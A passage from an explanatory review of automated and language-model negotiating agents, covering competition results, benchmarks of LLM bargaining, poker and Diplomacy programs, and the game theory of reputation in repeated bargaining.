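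The constraints mainly made the talks shorter, saving an average of 75 messages per negotiation, though the median saving was only 8. The random bidders saved by far the most when no deal was possible and the agents could find this out sooner. The experiment gave constraints to both sides at once and assumed they were true, so it can't show what one negotiator would gain by inferring the limits of another that hides them.

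### Second place in the 2022 league

ChargingBoul, which classifies each opponent from its record of their last negotiation, came second for individual payoff in ANAC's 2022 Automated Negotiation League. It averaged 0.724, 0.001 behind the winner. That year, the league gave every agent a directory where it could save and load any data at each negotiation. The league had banned or restricted learning between sessions in earlier years, but the organisers made it the main challenge in 2022.

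ChargingBoul's result combines a good default strategy, a model of preferences built during the talks, and carried-over information. A later test gives some idea of how much the learning mattered. A bug had kept another entrant from reaching agreement in most of its negotiations, so the organisers ran an unofficial second tournament after that entrant's designers fixed the bug. ChargingBoul came first with 0.742. According to Shymanski, who designed the agent, it also came first when the agents ran without their learning mechanisms. Its default strategy must therefore have been strong, but its rivals had lost their learning too, and a ranking doesn't show how far ChargingBoul's own payoff fell.

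The choice of opponents affects tournament scores much more than opponent models did in Baarslag and colleagues' experiment. ChargingBoul averaged 0.62 and finished tenth in a test that the developers of another agent, ANOTO, ran with several strong negotiators, but it averaged about 0.96 against the reinforcement-learning agent that did poorly against 2022 entrants. That difference is about 25 times the gain from the best opponent model, so a margin of 0.001 in one tournament is almost no evidence of which method is better. Even a simple rule can do well. MiCRO, which has no opponent model and makes a new concession only if its opponent has made at least as many different offers as it has, came 9th of 19 in 2022 and 2nd of 15 in 2023, according to *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa, 2025).

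### Adapting before the talks begin

A developer can also fit a strategy to its likely opponents in advance. Renting, Hoos and Jonker (2020), in *Automated Configuration of Negotiation Strategies*, built an agent with adjustable settings and had a program search for the best ones. The agent gives each possible deal the score

*F*(*t*) × (own payoff) + (1 − *F*(*t*)) × (concession score), where *F*(*t*) = *w* × (1 − *t*^(1/*e*)).

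Here *t* is the fraction of the time used, *w* is the weight on the agent's own payoff at the start, and *e* sets the pace of concession, as in the time-based strategies described earlier. The concession score measures how good the deal is for the opponent, either on its own or compared with the opponent's past offers. With *w* = 0.9 and *e* = 0.5, the weight on the agent's own payoff is 0.9 at the start, 0.675 halfway through and zero at the deadline. The search chooses *w*, *e*, one of five definitions of the concession score, and settings for when to accept an offer and how thoroughly to look through the possible deals.

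For practice, the researchers used 20 opponents and 56 bargaining problems, which makes 1,120 negotiations. Each could last up to a minute, so trying a single combination of settings on all of them could take more than 18 hours. The search program, SMAC, saves time by testing each combination on a few negotiations and dropping the bad ones early. It uses the results so far to predict which combinations are worth trying next.

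In a simulated tournament of negotiations it had not practised on, the tuned agent's average payoff was 5.1% higher than the next-best agent's. When Renting and colleagues removed the tuned agent from the tournament, the top agent led the runner-up by only about 0.01%.

All the tuning took place during development, and the settings did not change during a negotiation. The agent still reacted to its opponents, using a frequency model to estimate their preferences, but the search did not adjust that model. The margin is larger than the 1.9% that Baarslag and colleagues measured. However, it compares the agent with rivals that other people designed, not with the same agent before tuning, so the two percentages can't be used to tell whether tuning or opponent modelling adds more.

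A single group of settings still has to work against every opponent. The follow-up was the portfolio agent described earlier, which picks a tuned strategy for each opponent. Ilany and Gal had previously built an agent that chose a strategy to suit the bargaining problem but ignored the opponent. Renting and colleagues report that the portfolio agent beat the runner-up in its tournament by 5.6%. Its 6.2% gain over the best single strategy is more informative, because it comes closer to comparing the same negotiator with and without adaptation. However, the agent adapted between negotiations rather than within them.

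### Libratus and Pluribus

Programs have also beaten experts at poker, a game in which people bluff and try to read each other, while adapting very little to particular opponents. Libratus, built by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University, played two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four leading professionals in January 2017. Over 120,000 hands, it won an average of about $14.70 in chips per hand, with the larger of the two compulsory opening bets set at $100.

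According to *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018), Libratus computed a rough strategy for the whole game before the match by playing against itself. As each hand progressed, it computed a more detailed strategy for the rest of that hand, accounting for all the cards its opponent might hold. It therefore drew inferences about hidden cards, much as a negotiator does about a hidden reservation value, but it didn't try to learn an opponent's habits.

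Libratus carried some information over from one day to the next. Overnight, it computed responses to the bet sizes that the professionals had used most often and that its rough strategy didn't cover. This filled gaps in its own play rather than exploiting a particular player's mistakes.

Libratus could safely ignore its opponents' habits because two-player poker is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In such a game, a player that follows an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average, whatever the opponent does. Negotiators don't have this protection, since both sides can lose a profitable deal if the talks fail. In the simulated fishing dispute, the agent that stuck to its equilibrium strategy often lost deals this way.

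The same researchers built Pluribus to play six-player poker, where an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019), Pluribus played 10,000 hands against groups of five professionals. It won an average of 4.8% of the larger compulsory bet per hand, with a standard error of 2.5%, so the evidence for its advantage is weaker than for Libratus. Pluribus estimated which cards its opponents might hold and prepared for several ways they might play the rest of the hand, but it did not adapt its strategy to the opponents it faced. The professionals kept the same aliases throughout and could study the tendencies of Pluribus and of each other from one hand to the next.

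Libratus and Pluribus chose their actions only for the expected winnings in the current hand, and they began every hand with the same number of chips as their opponents. Human players sometimes make a bad bluff on purpose and let their opponents see it, hoping that the opponents will call too often in later hands. If each hand counts as an episode, these players have a cross-episode goal. The programs won without this tactic, but neither match tested whether it would have increased their winnings.

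### CICERO

Diplomacy is closer to bargaining than poker is, because players need allies and can gain by cooperating. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (Meta Fundamental AI Research Diplomacy Team, 2022) reports that CICERO played 40 games against 82 people in an online league. It averaged 25.8% of the points in a game, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game.

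CICERO adapted to the other players throughout each game. It predicted each player's next moves from the board, their recent moves and its conversation with them. It adjusted these predictions by assuming that players pursue their own interests but don't stray far from how people usually play. It used the predictions to choose its moves, and wrote messages to fit the plan. If an ally's message made an attack seem more likely, CICERO could change both its moves and what it said next.

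The skill CICERO brought to each new game came partly from training on about 40,000 human games with dialogue. Its predictions about a player used only the current game, and its estimates of future reward ended with that game, so it had no cross-episode goal. The Meta team notes that even within a game, CICERO considered dialogue only in terms of the moves players would make on the current turn, and did not model how a message might affect a relationship over the rest of the game.

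The league did not include a version of CICERO without these inferences, so we can't tell from its score how much they contributed. Other evidence indicates that much of CICERO's strength was tactical. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested two versions of a related program, Diplodocus, in a form of Diplomacy without messages. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, both versions had a higher average score than every person who played more than two games.

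In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) studied CICERO's communication in two dozen games with people, covering more than 200 hours of human play. CICERO consistently outplayed the humans but had difficulty with deception and persuasion. The researchers conclude that it relied on strategy and fell short of what a communicative, cooperative program could do. Its win record is therefore weak evidence that it was a good negotiator.

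CICERO's league results also can't show what a reputation would have been worth, because it played anonymously. Players who had found it reliable or been betrayed by it couldn't recognise it in another game and treat it accordingly, so it had nothing to gain by giving up points to look trustworthy later. Measuring the value of a reputation would require the same program to play some games under a lasting name and others under new names, against players of similar ability. The lasting name might help by attracting allies who expect the program to keep its word, or it might hurt because players who know how strong the program is may join forces against it early.

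## Do language-model negotiators turn what they infer into better deals?

In CICERO, a language model wrote the messages and a separate planning program chose the moves. In more recent tests, a general-purpose language model usually does both. It reads the other side's messages, infers what that side wants and decides what to offer. Many of these models also write out their reasoning before each offer, so researchers can compare what a model infers about the other side with the offer it then makes.

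That comparison helps explain a bad deal. Suppose the parts buyer pays $8.50 a bracket to a supplier that would have accepted $6. The buyer may have thought the supplier's limit was $8. It may have estimated the limit correctly and raised its offer anyway. Or it may have started from a weak position, because the factory was about to run out of brackets and the supplier knew it. A more accurate opponent model would help only in the first case.

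### Telling one side what the other wants

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) at Salesforce tested how a negotiator performs when it doesn't have to guess the other side's preferences. They had a buyer and a seller negotiate a car purchase with ten terms: price, delivery time, down payment, trade-in value, model, colour, interior, warranty, service and accessories. For each trial, they randomly assigned how much each side cared about each term. Both agents ran on Qwen3-235B, a 2025 model from Alibaba.

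Cosentino and colleagues ran 100 trials in each of four conditions. In some trials, one or both agents received a list that ranked the other side's preferences as critical, important or flexible, along with advice on exploiting it. The advice was to demand something in return for whatever the other side badly needed, and to offer just enough for the other side to accept. A payoff of 1 means an agent got its ideal contract, and 0 means it got the worst contract in its permitted range, which is also its reservation value.

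| Who received the list | Buyer's payoff | Seller's payoff | Talks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both sides | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Informing only the seller raised the buyer's payoff by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. The buyer's gain is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The seller's loss is less certain, at about 1.7 times its standard error, but the list clearly did not give the seller the expected advantage.

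The averages appear to cover only talks that ended in a deal. If failed talks count as zero, the seller's average falls from 0.388 to 0.314 when it alone has the list, and the buyer's stays at about 0.56. But the failure rates are noisy. When Cosentino and colleagues reran the condition with no lists for a second experiment, 5% of talks failed instead of 13%.

The result was similar with DeepSeek-R1, another 2025 model. Informing only the seller raised the buyer's payoff by 0.070 and lowered the seller's by 0.016, while the failure rate barely changed. Informing only the buyer slightly lowered the buyer's payoff.

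Cosentino and colleagues used a language model to extract each agent's beliefs from its written reasoning. A belief counted as correct if it named one of the counterpart's five strongest preferences and got the direction right. Buyers whose instructions listed the seller's preferences were more than 70% accurate by the middle of the talks. One of them noted before the first offer that the seller wanted a high price, a sedan and annual service, but cared little about trade-in value or the down payment, so it could push on those. This accuracy mostly shows that the agents could read and remember their instructions. Agents without a list also did better than chance, but the experiment mainly tests how agents use information, not whether they can infer it.

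### Concessions without compensation

To find out where the informed side's advantage went, Cosentino and colleagues compared each offer with the same agent's previous one. The first measure is how far the agent moved towards what it believed the counterpart wanted:

concession = Σ max(0, *d*_f × Δ_f).

The sum covers every term *f* on which the agent's reasoning mentioned the counterpart's preference. Δ_f is the change in the agent's offer on that term, scaled so that its full permitted range equals 1. *d*_f is +1 if the agent thinks the counterpart wants more of the term and −1 if it thinks the counterpart wants less. The second measure is how much the same change helped the agent on its own *K* most important terms:

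own gain = (1/*K*) × Σ sign(θ_k) × Δ_k,

where sign(θ_k) is +1 or −1 depending on which direction the agent prefers.

Suppose a seller believes the buyer wants fast delivery and cuts the delivery time from 40 days to 30, a concession of 0.19 of its 7-to-60-day range. In the same offer, it raises the price from $35,000 to $38,000, which is 0.10 of its price range. If the seller's two most important terms are price and trade-in value, its own gain is 0.05. If it had left the price alone, its gain would have been zero.

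On turns with a concession, the agents' own average gain was typically near zero or negative. When only one side had the list, that side tended to get the least in return for its concessions. Qwen sellers generally moved towards what they thought the buyer wanted, while Qwen buyers held back what they thought the seller wanted. With DeepSeek-R1, both buyers and sellers were accommodating.

These measures can make good bargaining look bad. If a seller offers faster delivery and the buyer replies with a higher price, the seller's measured gain on its own turn doesn't include that increase. The final contracts are better evidence. When the two sides wanted different options for the model, interior, warranty or service, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers that gave up their preferred model or interior got about the same price as sellers that kept it, differing by less than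 $1,000 on average. Price made up only 17% of the buyer's utility, while the terms with a choice of options made up more than half, so sellers were giving away much of what buyers valued for almost nothing in return.

The instructions may have encouraged this, since they told the agents that reaching a deal was important and, from the sixteenth turn, told them to converge on terms. But buyers and sellers had the same instructions, so the pressure to agree doesn't explain why Qwen sellers conceded more than Qwen buyers.

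Across 123 negotiations over a sedan, the opening price strongly predicted the final price, while the weight that either side placed on price predicted little. A seller that cares mainly about price should trade other terms for a higher price, but these sellers generally didn't. Cosentino and colleagues did not assign opening prices at random, so the pattern doesn't prove that a seller could raise the final price just by opening higher.

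They then tried to fix the problem with a template. Before every offer, each agent had to name something to concede and something to demand in return, then combine them in a sentence of the form "I'll give them this if they give me that". When both sides had lists, the template changed the buyer's payoff from 0.725 to 0.696 and the seller's from 0.440 to 0.463. Failed talks rose from 13% to 20%, a change no larger than the difference between the two runs without lists. The average distance from the nearest efficient deal hardly changed, from 0.053 to 0.058. The lists alone had reduced that distance from 0.084 to 0.053, so information made the deals more efficient even though it didn't reliably help the side that had it.

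In one negotiation, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller replied by offering the accessories, but only if the allowance went back to $5,000. Each proposal was a sensible trade in itself, but the two agents never built on each other's offers.

A plan that lasts longer than one turn may work better. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) simulates six countries that negotiate tariffs and shares of one another's trade. After the countries sign, a program calculates how much trade actually takes place and scores each country's economy from 0 to 100. Every language-model agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The simplest agent reached agreement on 75% of its proposals but scored only 57.1, because many agreements were impossible to carry out or did little good.

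Kong and colleagues improved an agent by adding one component at a time. It scored 55.3 with a memory of past deals and 59.0 once it also had a model of each opponent. They then added a planner that set a main demand, a limit on concessions and a fallback, and later messages had to follow this plan. This raised the score to 63.9, a slightly larger gain than the one from modelling opponents. Reviewing the results of past deals raised it to 68.8. However, each component's contribution may depend on when it was added, and some of the improvement may come from proposing feasible terms rather than from harder bargaining.

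### Bargaining with a known program

When two language models negotiate, a good result for one may only mean that the other negotiated poorly. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with TERMS-Bench, a test in which 13 language models negotiated a price with a fixed program. The program has a hidden price limit, a level of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. It decides what to offer and when to accept, and a language model only puts its decisions into words.

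Each model played 1,800 negotiations. In a third of them, no price could satisfy both sides, and the models almost never made a deal. In the rest, every model except GPT-4o-mini reached a deal more than 93% of the time. Payoffs varied much more than deal rates. Claude Opus 4.6 captured 0.694 of the gap between the two sides' limits, Claude Opus 4.7 captured 0.660, GPT-5.5 captured 0.606 and GPT-4o-mini captured 0.189. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed the most deals but captured only 0.522. A simple rule that gave up 30% of the remaining distance to its own limit with each offer captured 0.387, about twice as much as GPT-4o-mini.

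Since they knew exactly how the program behaved, Zhang and colleagues could compute a near-optimal way to bargain with it. They then ran the same negotiations with different amounts of help. In one version, the model received the correct probabilities for the program's hidden traits, updated every round. In another, it learned the traits themselves. The improvement from the correct probabilities measures how much payoff the model had lost through poor inference. The further improvement from knowing the traits measures the cost of the remaining uncertainty. Whatever gap is left shows how much the model loses even when it has full information. As shares of each model's total gap to the near-optimal policy, the results were:

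| Model | Poor inference | Remaining uncertainty | Failure to act on full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | about 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |

GPT-4o-mini's figure is negative because the correct probabilities slightly lowered its payoff. Opus 4.7's figure is negative because it did better than the computed policy once it knew the traits. This was possible because the computed policy only approximates the best one.

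GPT-4o-mini clearly fails to act on what it knows, while Opus 4.7 has a narrower problem. If the parts buyer ran on Opus 4.7 and knew that the supplier's limit was $6, it would presumably bargain very well. If it knew only how likely each possible limit was, it might do little better than with its own rough guess. Zhang and colleagues attribute this loss to uncertainty, but they also describe the computed policy as the best possible response given the prior probabilities, which implies that it too has to bargain without knowing the traits. If so, much of Opus 4.7's loss also comes from failing to act well on what it knows, in this case the probabilities.

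The models were also poor at inference. Each round they reported their beliefs about the program, and no leading model's estimates became more accurate over ten rounds. But correcting those beliefs added little to their payoffs, and Grok 4.20, which had the most accurate beliefs, captured a middling 0.601. In this test, poor decisions therefore explain more of the shortfall than poor inference does.

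Every model earned less when the program's messages gave useful hints about its real stance than when they gave little away. The loss ranged from 0.009 to 0.063, and for 9 of the 13 models it was too large to attribute to chance. Zhang and colleagues found that friendly messages led the models to concede too much, while pressure made their bargaining less reliable. These models shared the weakness of the car sellers, which used what they knew about the buyer to please it.

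Ten models later took a similar test alongside GPT-4o-mini, with prices from 831 Amazon products. All eleven ranked nearly the same as in the main test, with a rank correlation of 0.90. This makes it less likely that the main test's artificial prices caused the differences between models.

Revealing the program's hidden traits greatly helped Opus 4.7, whereas revealing the buyer's preferences did not help a seller running on Qwen3-235B. Opus 4.7 is newer and stronger, but its task was also easier. A negotiator that knows a price limit can ask for a price close to it, while one with a list of preferences still has to work out which of ten terms to trade for which, and how hard to push. Cosentino and colleagues did not run newer models on the car purchase, so their result may not hold for newer ones. The strongest models in Zhang and colleagues' test date from the first half of 2026, and later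 ones may handle uncertainty better.

### Accurate estimates and failed agreements

In the six-party talks over a sports facility described earlier, better estimates sometimes helped. Konishi and colleagues ran every agent on GPT-4.1 and repeated the talks 500 times with each method. All six parties reached agreement in 37% of runs when the agents made no explicit estimates of one another's preferences. The rate rose to 46% when only the lead negotiator used Bayesian estimates based on offers and remarks, and to 62% when every agent did.

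But accuracy alone does not explain the improvement. Konishi and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 estimate the preferences directly, without Bayesian updating. The lead negotiator's average squared error was 163, almost as low as the 159 with the full Bayesian method. When every agent used direct estimates, however, all six agreed in only 32% of runs, fewer than with no estimates. Bayesian estimates based only on offers were less accurate but led to full agreement in 56% of runs.

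Konishi and colleagues suggest that their method worked better because its errors were more evenly spread across the parties. The method based only on offers doesn't fit this explanation well, because it did much better than direct estimation even though its errors were the most uneven of the three, ranging from 112 for the mayor to 324 for the environmental group.

A deal counted as valid if it satisfied at least five parties, including the two with vetoes, and only 21 of the 720 possible deals did. In the runs without explicit estimates, someone still proposed a valid deal 97% of the time, but only 76% of those runs ended with one, so in about a fifth of them the agents found a valid deal but didn't agree on it. These figures measure whether the parties agreed, so they can't show that better estimates help an agent get more for itself.

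### Patience and starting position

A negotiator can also earn little because it loses more from delay than the other side does. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* varies this difference in 9,840 negotiations between language models over supply contracts. The buyer and seller agree on a quantity and a total payment. Each unit costs the seller 30 to make and sells for 60 in shops. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high (about 80 units) or low (about 40). The nine models are a flagship, a mid-tier and a baseline model from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The study compares their results with an equilibrium in which both sides update their beliefs correctly and respond as well as possible.

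When models negotiated against copies of themselves, they reached agreement 98.9% of the time and realised 95.4% of the possible surplus, before accounting for delay. Flagship models realised 98.9%, mid-tier models 96.4% and baseline models 91.0%. The experiment could explain only about 7% of the variation in surplus. Capability tier accounted for 66% of that explained variation, or less than 5% of the total.

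The weakest (baseline) models often failed to apply information they already had. Their instructions were to refuse any contract that would lose them money. In 19.2% of negotiations between baseline models, one side accepted such a contract, compared with 0.6% for mid-tier models and none for flagships. GPT-4o-mini's rate was 36.2%. Most of the errors came from buyers that overestimated their revenue.

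Stronger models still took longer than necessary. The average negotiation lasted 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. A seller that makes the first offer should propose a contract that only a high-demand buyer would accept, because a refusal then reveals that demand is low. The language-model sellers instead first proposed 60.5 units on average, roughly midway between high and low demand. By choosing an uninformative offer, they missed a chance to learn the buyer's type, so poor decisions can cause poor inference.

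Of the factors tested, patience had the largest effect on how the surplus was split. Patience was set by a discount factor for delay within the talks, and each side knew both factors. A buyer with a factor of 0.9 facing a seller with 0.4 got 70.9% of the surplus on average. With the factors reversed, the buyer got 40.2%. In equilibrium, those shares would have been about 91% and 13%, so the models gained less from a strong position and lost less from a weak one than equilibrium predicts. Patience accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that the experiment could explain, which is about 14% of the total. Making the first offer barely mattered. Buyers got 54.1% when they opened and 52.8% when they didn't.

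Skill also affected the split. GPT-5.2 kept 64.8% of the surplus when it sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, which kept only 47.7% when it sold to GPT-5.2. Both pairings covered the same set of discount factors, so the difference can't come from a better starting position. GPT-5.2 held out longer as a seller and earned an average profit of $931, compared with GPT-5-mini's $680.

A strong model from one company can do badly against a model from another. Alibaba's flagship Qwen3-Max kept only 27.3% of the surplus when selling to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro kept 47.9% as a seller and 66.7% as a buyer, and its reasoning shows that it opened with aggressive offers. Cosentino and colleagues' accommodating sellers also ran on a Qwen model, so part of their weakness may be specific to that family. But DeepSeek-R1 sellers also made concessions without getting much in return, so the model family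 can't be the whole explanation.

### What single negotiations measure

In the car purchases, the six-party talks, the supply contracts and the main version of TERMS-Bench, every negotiation starts afresh and is scored separately, so an agent can't gain anything later by accepting a worse deal now. The gap between 0.189 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.694 for Claude Opus 4.6 is therefore a difference in skill between agents that had no cross-episode goal. A developer could in principle close the gap without giving the weaker model one. But these tests can't show whether a cross-episode goal would increase a skilled negotiator's payoff, because no negotiation affects the next.

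Zhang and colleagues also ran a version that links purchases into a longer session. A merchant pays running costs, keeps its cash and its beliefs about suppliers from one purchase to the next, and must stop if it runs out of money. The five strongest of the seven models finished with average balances of $380 to $443. GPT-4o-mini finished with about $21 and went bankrupt in half its sessions. A merchant in this version could have a reason to accept a small, safe profit now to stay in business. The balances don't show whether any model did this, since better bargaining on each purchase would also leave the merchant with more cash.

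Kong and colleagues tested carried-over information more directly by running 20 simulations (which they call "episodes") in a row, each covering five years with talks once a year. One version of their agent kept its records of past deals, its opponent models and its revised strategy from one simulation to the next. Its average score rose from 58.2 in the first three simulations to 73.2 in the last three. Another version started each simulation with none of this information, but its score still rose from 58.4 to 65.2. Something else must have caused this rise, perhaps easier conditions in the later simulations. The final 8.0-point gap between the two versions is therefore a better estimate of what the information added than the full 15-point rise. Each simulation was scored separately, so the agent could use what it had learned from earlier ones but had no reason to sacrifice points in one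 to score higher in the next.

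## When do interests beyond the current negotiation raise payoff?

A negotiator can gain from considering future negotiations only if the outcome of the current one affects its results in them. In most of the tests described so far, it can't, because every negotiation starts afresh. Since the late 1970s, game theorists have studied the opposite case, in which each new counterpart can see how earlier negotiations ended.

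### The monthly supplier

A supplier meets a new buyer each month, and the two have 10 to divide. The buyer offers the supplier either 2 or 6 and keeps the rest. If the supplier refuses, both get nothing and the buyer never returns.

A supplier that cares only about this month accepts 2, because 2 is better than nothing. A buyer that knows this offers 2 and keeps 8, so the supplier earns 2 a month for as long as it trades. Better haggling wouldn't help, because the supplier can't make a counter-offer.

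Now suppose buyers can see every offer the supplier has accepted or refused. They expect a supplier that has never accepted 2 to refuse it, so they offer such a supplier 6 and keep 4. Once a supplier has accepted 2, buyers expect it to accept 2 again, so they offer it 2 from then on.

One month, a buyer offers 2 to a supplier with a clean record anyway. With a discount factor of γ, the supplier's two choices are worth:

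- Accept: 2 + 2γ + 2γ² + … = 2/(1 − γ)
- Refuse: 0 + 6γ + 6γ² + … = 6γ/(1 − γ)

Refusing is at least as good as accepting when 6γ ≥ 2, which means γ ≥ 1/3. At γ = 1/3, both choices are worth 3. At γ = 0.9, refusing is worth 54 and accepting is worth 20. At γ = 0.2, refusing is worth 1.5 and accepting is worth 2.5. The threshold is the low offer divided by the high one, so a supplier choosing between 5 now and 6 later would need a γ of at least 5/6 for refusing to be at least as good.

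A supplier that is patient enough may never have to make this sacrifice. If buyers expect it to refuse 2, they offer 6 from the first month, and it earns three times as much without turning anyone down. These payoffs are the same whether the supplier's AI itself has an interest in later months or only the firm that uses it does.

### Why buyers would believe the record

The threshold of 1/3 assumes that buyers have particular expectations, but other expectations would be just as consistent. If every buyer offers 2 regardless of the record, the supplier gains nothing by refusing, so it accepts, as the buyers expected. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, found the same problem with a monopolist that cuts its prices to deter new competitors. With an endless series of competitors, it is easy to construct an equilibrium in which the price cuts deter them,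 but many other equilibria exist.

If everyone knows when the supplier will stop trading, its reputation seems to have no effect. Suppose it trades from January to December. In December it has no later buyers to influence, so it would accept 2, and the buyer offers 2. Refusing 2 in November therefore can't raise December's offer, so the supplier accepts 2 in November as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier month, back to January. Game theorists call this the *chain-store paradox*, after Reinhard Selten's version with a chain of shops. They consider it a paradox because it seems unreasonable that a long run of refusals wouldn't affect what the next buyer offers.

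Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, resolved the paradox by adding a small amount of uncertainty. They too modelled a monopolist facing a series of possible competitors, but the supplier example has the same structure. In that example, buyers think there is a small chance *p* that the supplier is a *committed type*, which refuses 2 whatever happens later, perhaps because its costs are higher than they look or its owner enjoys being tough. An ordinary supplier can pass for a committed one by refusing 2, but accepting 2 even once reveals that it is ordinary.

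An offer of 6 earns the buyer 4 for certain, while an offer of 2 earns it 8 if the supplier accepts. So the buyer should offer 6 if it thinks the supplier is more likely than not to refuse 2. In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, when *n* months remain, including its own, a buyer offers 6 to a supplier that no buyer has yet tested if *p* is above (1/2)^*n*.

Suppose *p* is 10%. With four months left, *p* is above (1/2)⁴ = 6.25%, so the buyer offers 6, as all the earlier buyers did. With three months left, *p* is below (1/2)³ = 12.5%, so the buyer offers 2. An ordinary supplier refuses this offer with probability 1/3, so the chance of a refusal is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 40%. If the supplier refuses, the next buyer's estimate of the probability that it is committed rises to 0.1/0.4 = 25%, and that buyer does equally well by offering 2 or 6. In the last month, an ordinary supplier accepts any offer.

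Over the year, an ordinary supplier that doesn't discount later months expects a total of 60, compared with 24 if buyers were sure it was ordinary. If *p* is only one in a thousand, buyers offer 6 while at least ten months remain, and the expected total is 36. Buyers' slight doubt that the supplier is ordinary therefore benefits it more when it faces a longer series of buyers.

Patience also matters in Kreps and Wilson's version with discounting, where an ordinary supplier gives in to the first offer of 2 if γ is below 1/(*a* + 1). Here *a* is the supplier's gain from a good offer divided by its loss from a refusal. The supplier gains 4 by getting 6 instead of 2 and loses 2 by refusing an offer of 2, so *a* = 2 and the threshold is again 1/3.

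The doubt can be even weaker. Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with observing that every buyer may know the supplier is ordinary, as long as buyers aren't sure the others know it. Each buyer then fears that the supplier will refuse 2 to impress the rest.

### What a patient negotiator can secure

A small chance that the supplier is a committed type helps it only if buyers suspect the right kind of commitment. A small chance that the player is committed to always giving way changes nothing, as Wolitzky (2024) points out in the MIT course notes *Lecture 9*. Buyers might also suspect several kinds of commitment at once, which makes the equilibrium hard to work out.

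*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) avoids this problem by finding a minimum payoff instead of solving for the equilibrium. It considers one long-lived player facing a series of opponents who each play once. The *Stackelberg payoff* is what the long-lived player would get if it could publicly commit to its best fixed course of action. For the supplier, that means refusing 2 and accepting 6, for a payoff of 6. If the opponents see any chance that the long-lived player is a type that always follows this course, its payoff in every equilibrium exceeds a bound that approaches the Stackelberg payoff as γ approaches 1.

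The proof in Wolitzky's notes counts how many times opponents can be wrong. A buyer offers 2 only if it thinks the chance of a refusal is at most one-half. By Bayes' rule, a refusal then at least doubles the buyers' estimate of the probability that the supplier is committed. Nine doublings raise that estimate from one in a thousand to 51%, and from then on every buyer offers 6. A supplier that always refuses 2 therefore goes without a deal in at most nine months.

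If those nine months all come at the start, the supplier's earnings are worth as much as a steady 6γ⁹ a month, which is 5.48 at γ = 0.99 but only 2.32 at γ = 0.9. Below about γ = 0.885, this guaranteed amount is less than the 2 a month the supplier could earn by always accepting. A γ of 1/3 is enough when buyers already believe the supplier's record, but a supplier that has to convince sceptical buyers may need to be far more patient.

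Levine and Fudenberg add a caution for games in which the players move in turn. Buyers learn how the supplier responds to an offer of 2 only if one of them makes that offer. As long as they all offer 6, they can't tell a supplier that would refuse 2 from one that would accept it. This doesn't hurt the supplier, which is already getting 6, but in other games this lack of information can lower the payoff that a patient player can secure.

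A supplier that meets the same buyer every month can rely on that buyer's memory instead of a public record. But the guarantee can fail when the two sides are equally patient.

### When the record doesn't help

Later counterparts have to see what the negotiator did. Suppose each buyer sees the supplier's record with probability *v* and otherwise offers 2. A supplier that always refuses 2 then averages 6*v* a month, and the threshold for γ rises from 1/3 to 1/(3*v*). If half of the buyers see the record, γ must be at least 2/3. If a third or fewer see it, refusing never pays, however patient the supplier is. *Essays on reputation and repeated games* similarly shows that if the record available to newcomers fades quickly enough, the long-lived player acts only for the present.

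The record also has to stay attached to the negotiator. If the supplier could freely trade under a new name, it could accept 2 and return the next month with a clean record. Buyers would soon stop treating a clean record as a sign of toughness. This is a practical concern for software, which can often get a new account more easily than a firm can change its name. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) deals with the economics of reputation in AI agent markets where identity doesn't persist.

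If buyers hear only rough reports of past deals, the supplier can sometimes accept 2 and leave them unsure whether it did. In *Reputation Effects*, Mailath (2007) explains that a patient player can still secure a high payoff from the start, but that its reputation is temporary under fairly general conditions. An occasional lapse does little harm, so the player keeps lapsing, and opponents eventually work out that it isn't committed.

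A negotiator may also not survive long enough to benefit. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) finds that when a player's own actions affect the chance that play ends for good, reputation can be useless even to a patient player whose every action is visible. If a month without income has a 50% chance of closing the supplier's business, refusing 2 raises the supplier's total payoff only if γ is at least 2/3. If the chance is two-thirds or more, refusing never raises it.

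Even a visible and lasting reputation can lower a negotiator's payoff when several negotiations happen at once. *Reputational Spillovers* (2026) models a central player that bargains with two others and has a single reputation for toughness in both negotiations. The central player's payoff is never higher than if the two negotiations took place in isolation, and it can be lower. For example, if a company's management gives way to one union, the other unions see this and expect it to give way to them too.

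### Stubbornness inside one negotiation

Economists also use "reputation" to mean what the current counterpart comes to believe about a negotiator during the talks. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, adapted Rubinstein's model so that either side might be obstinate, making one demand and never changing it. An ordinary negotiator can then gain by pretending to be obstinate. Levin (2006), in notes on the model also titled *Bargaining and Reputation*, compares the result to a war of attrition, in which each side holds out hoping the other will give up first.

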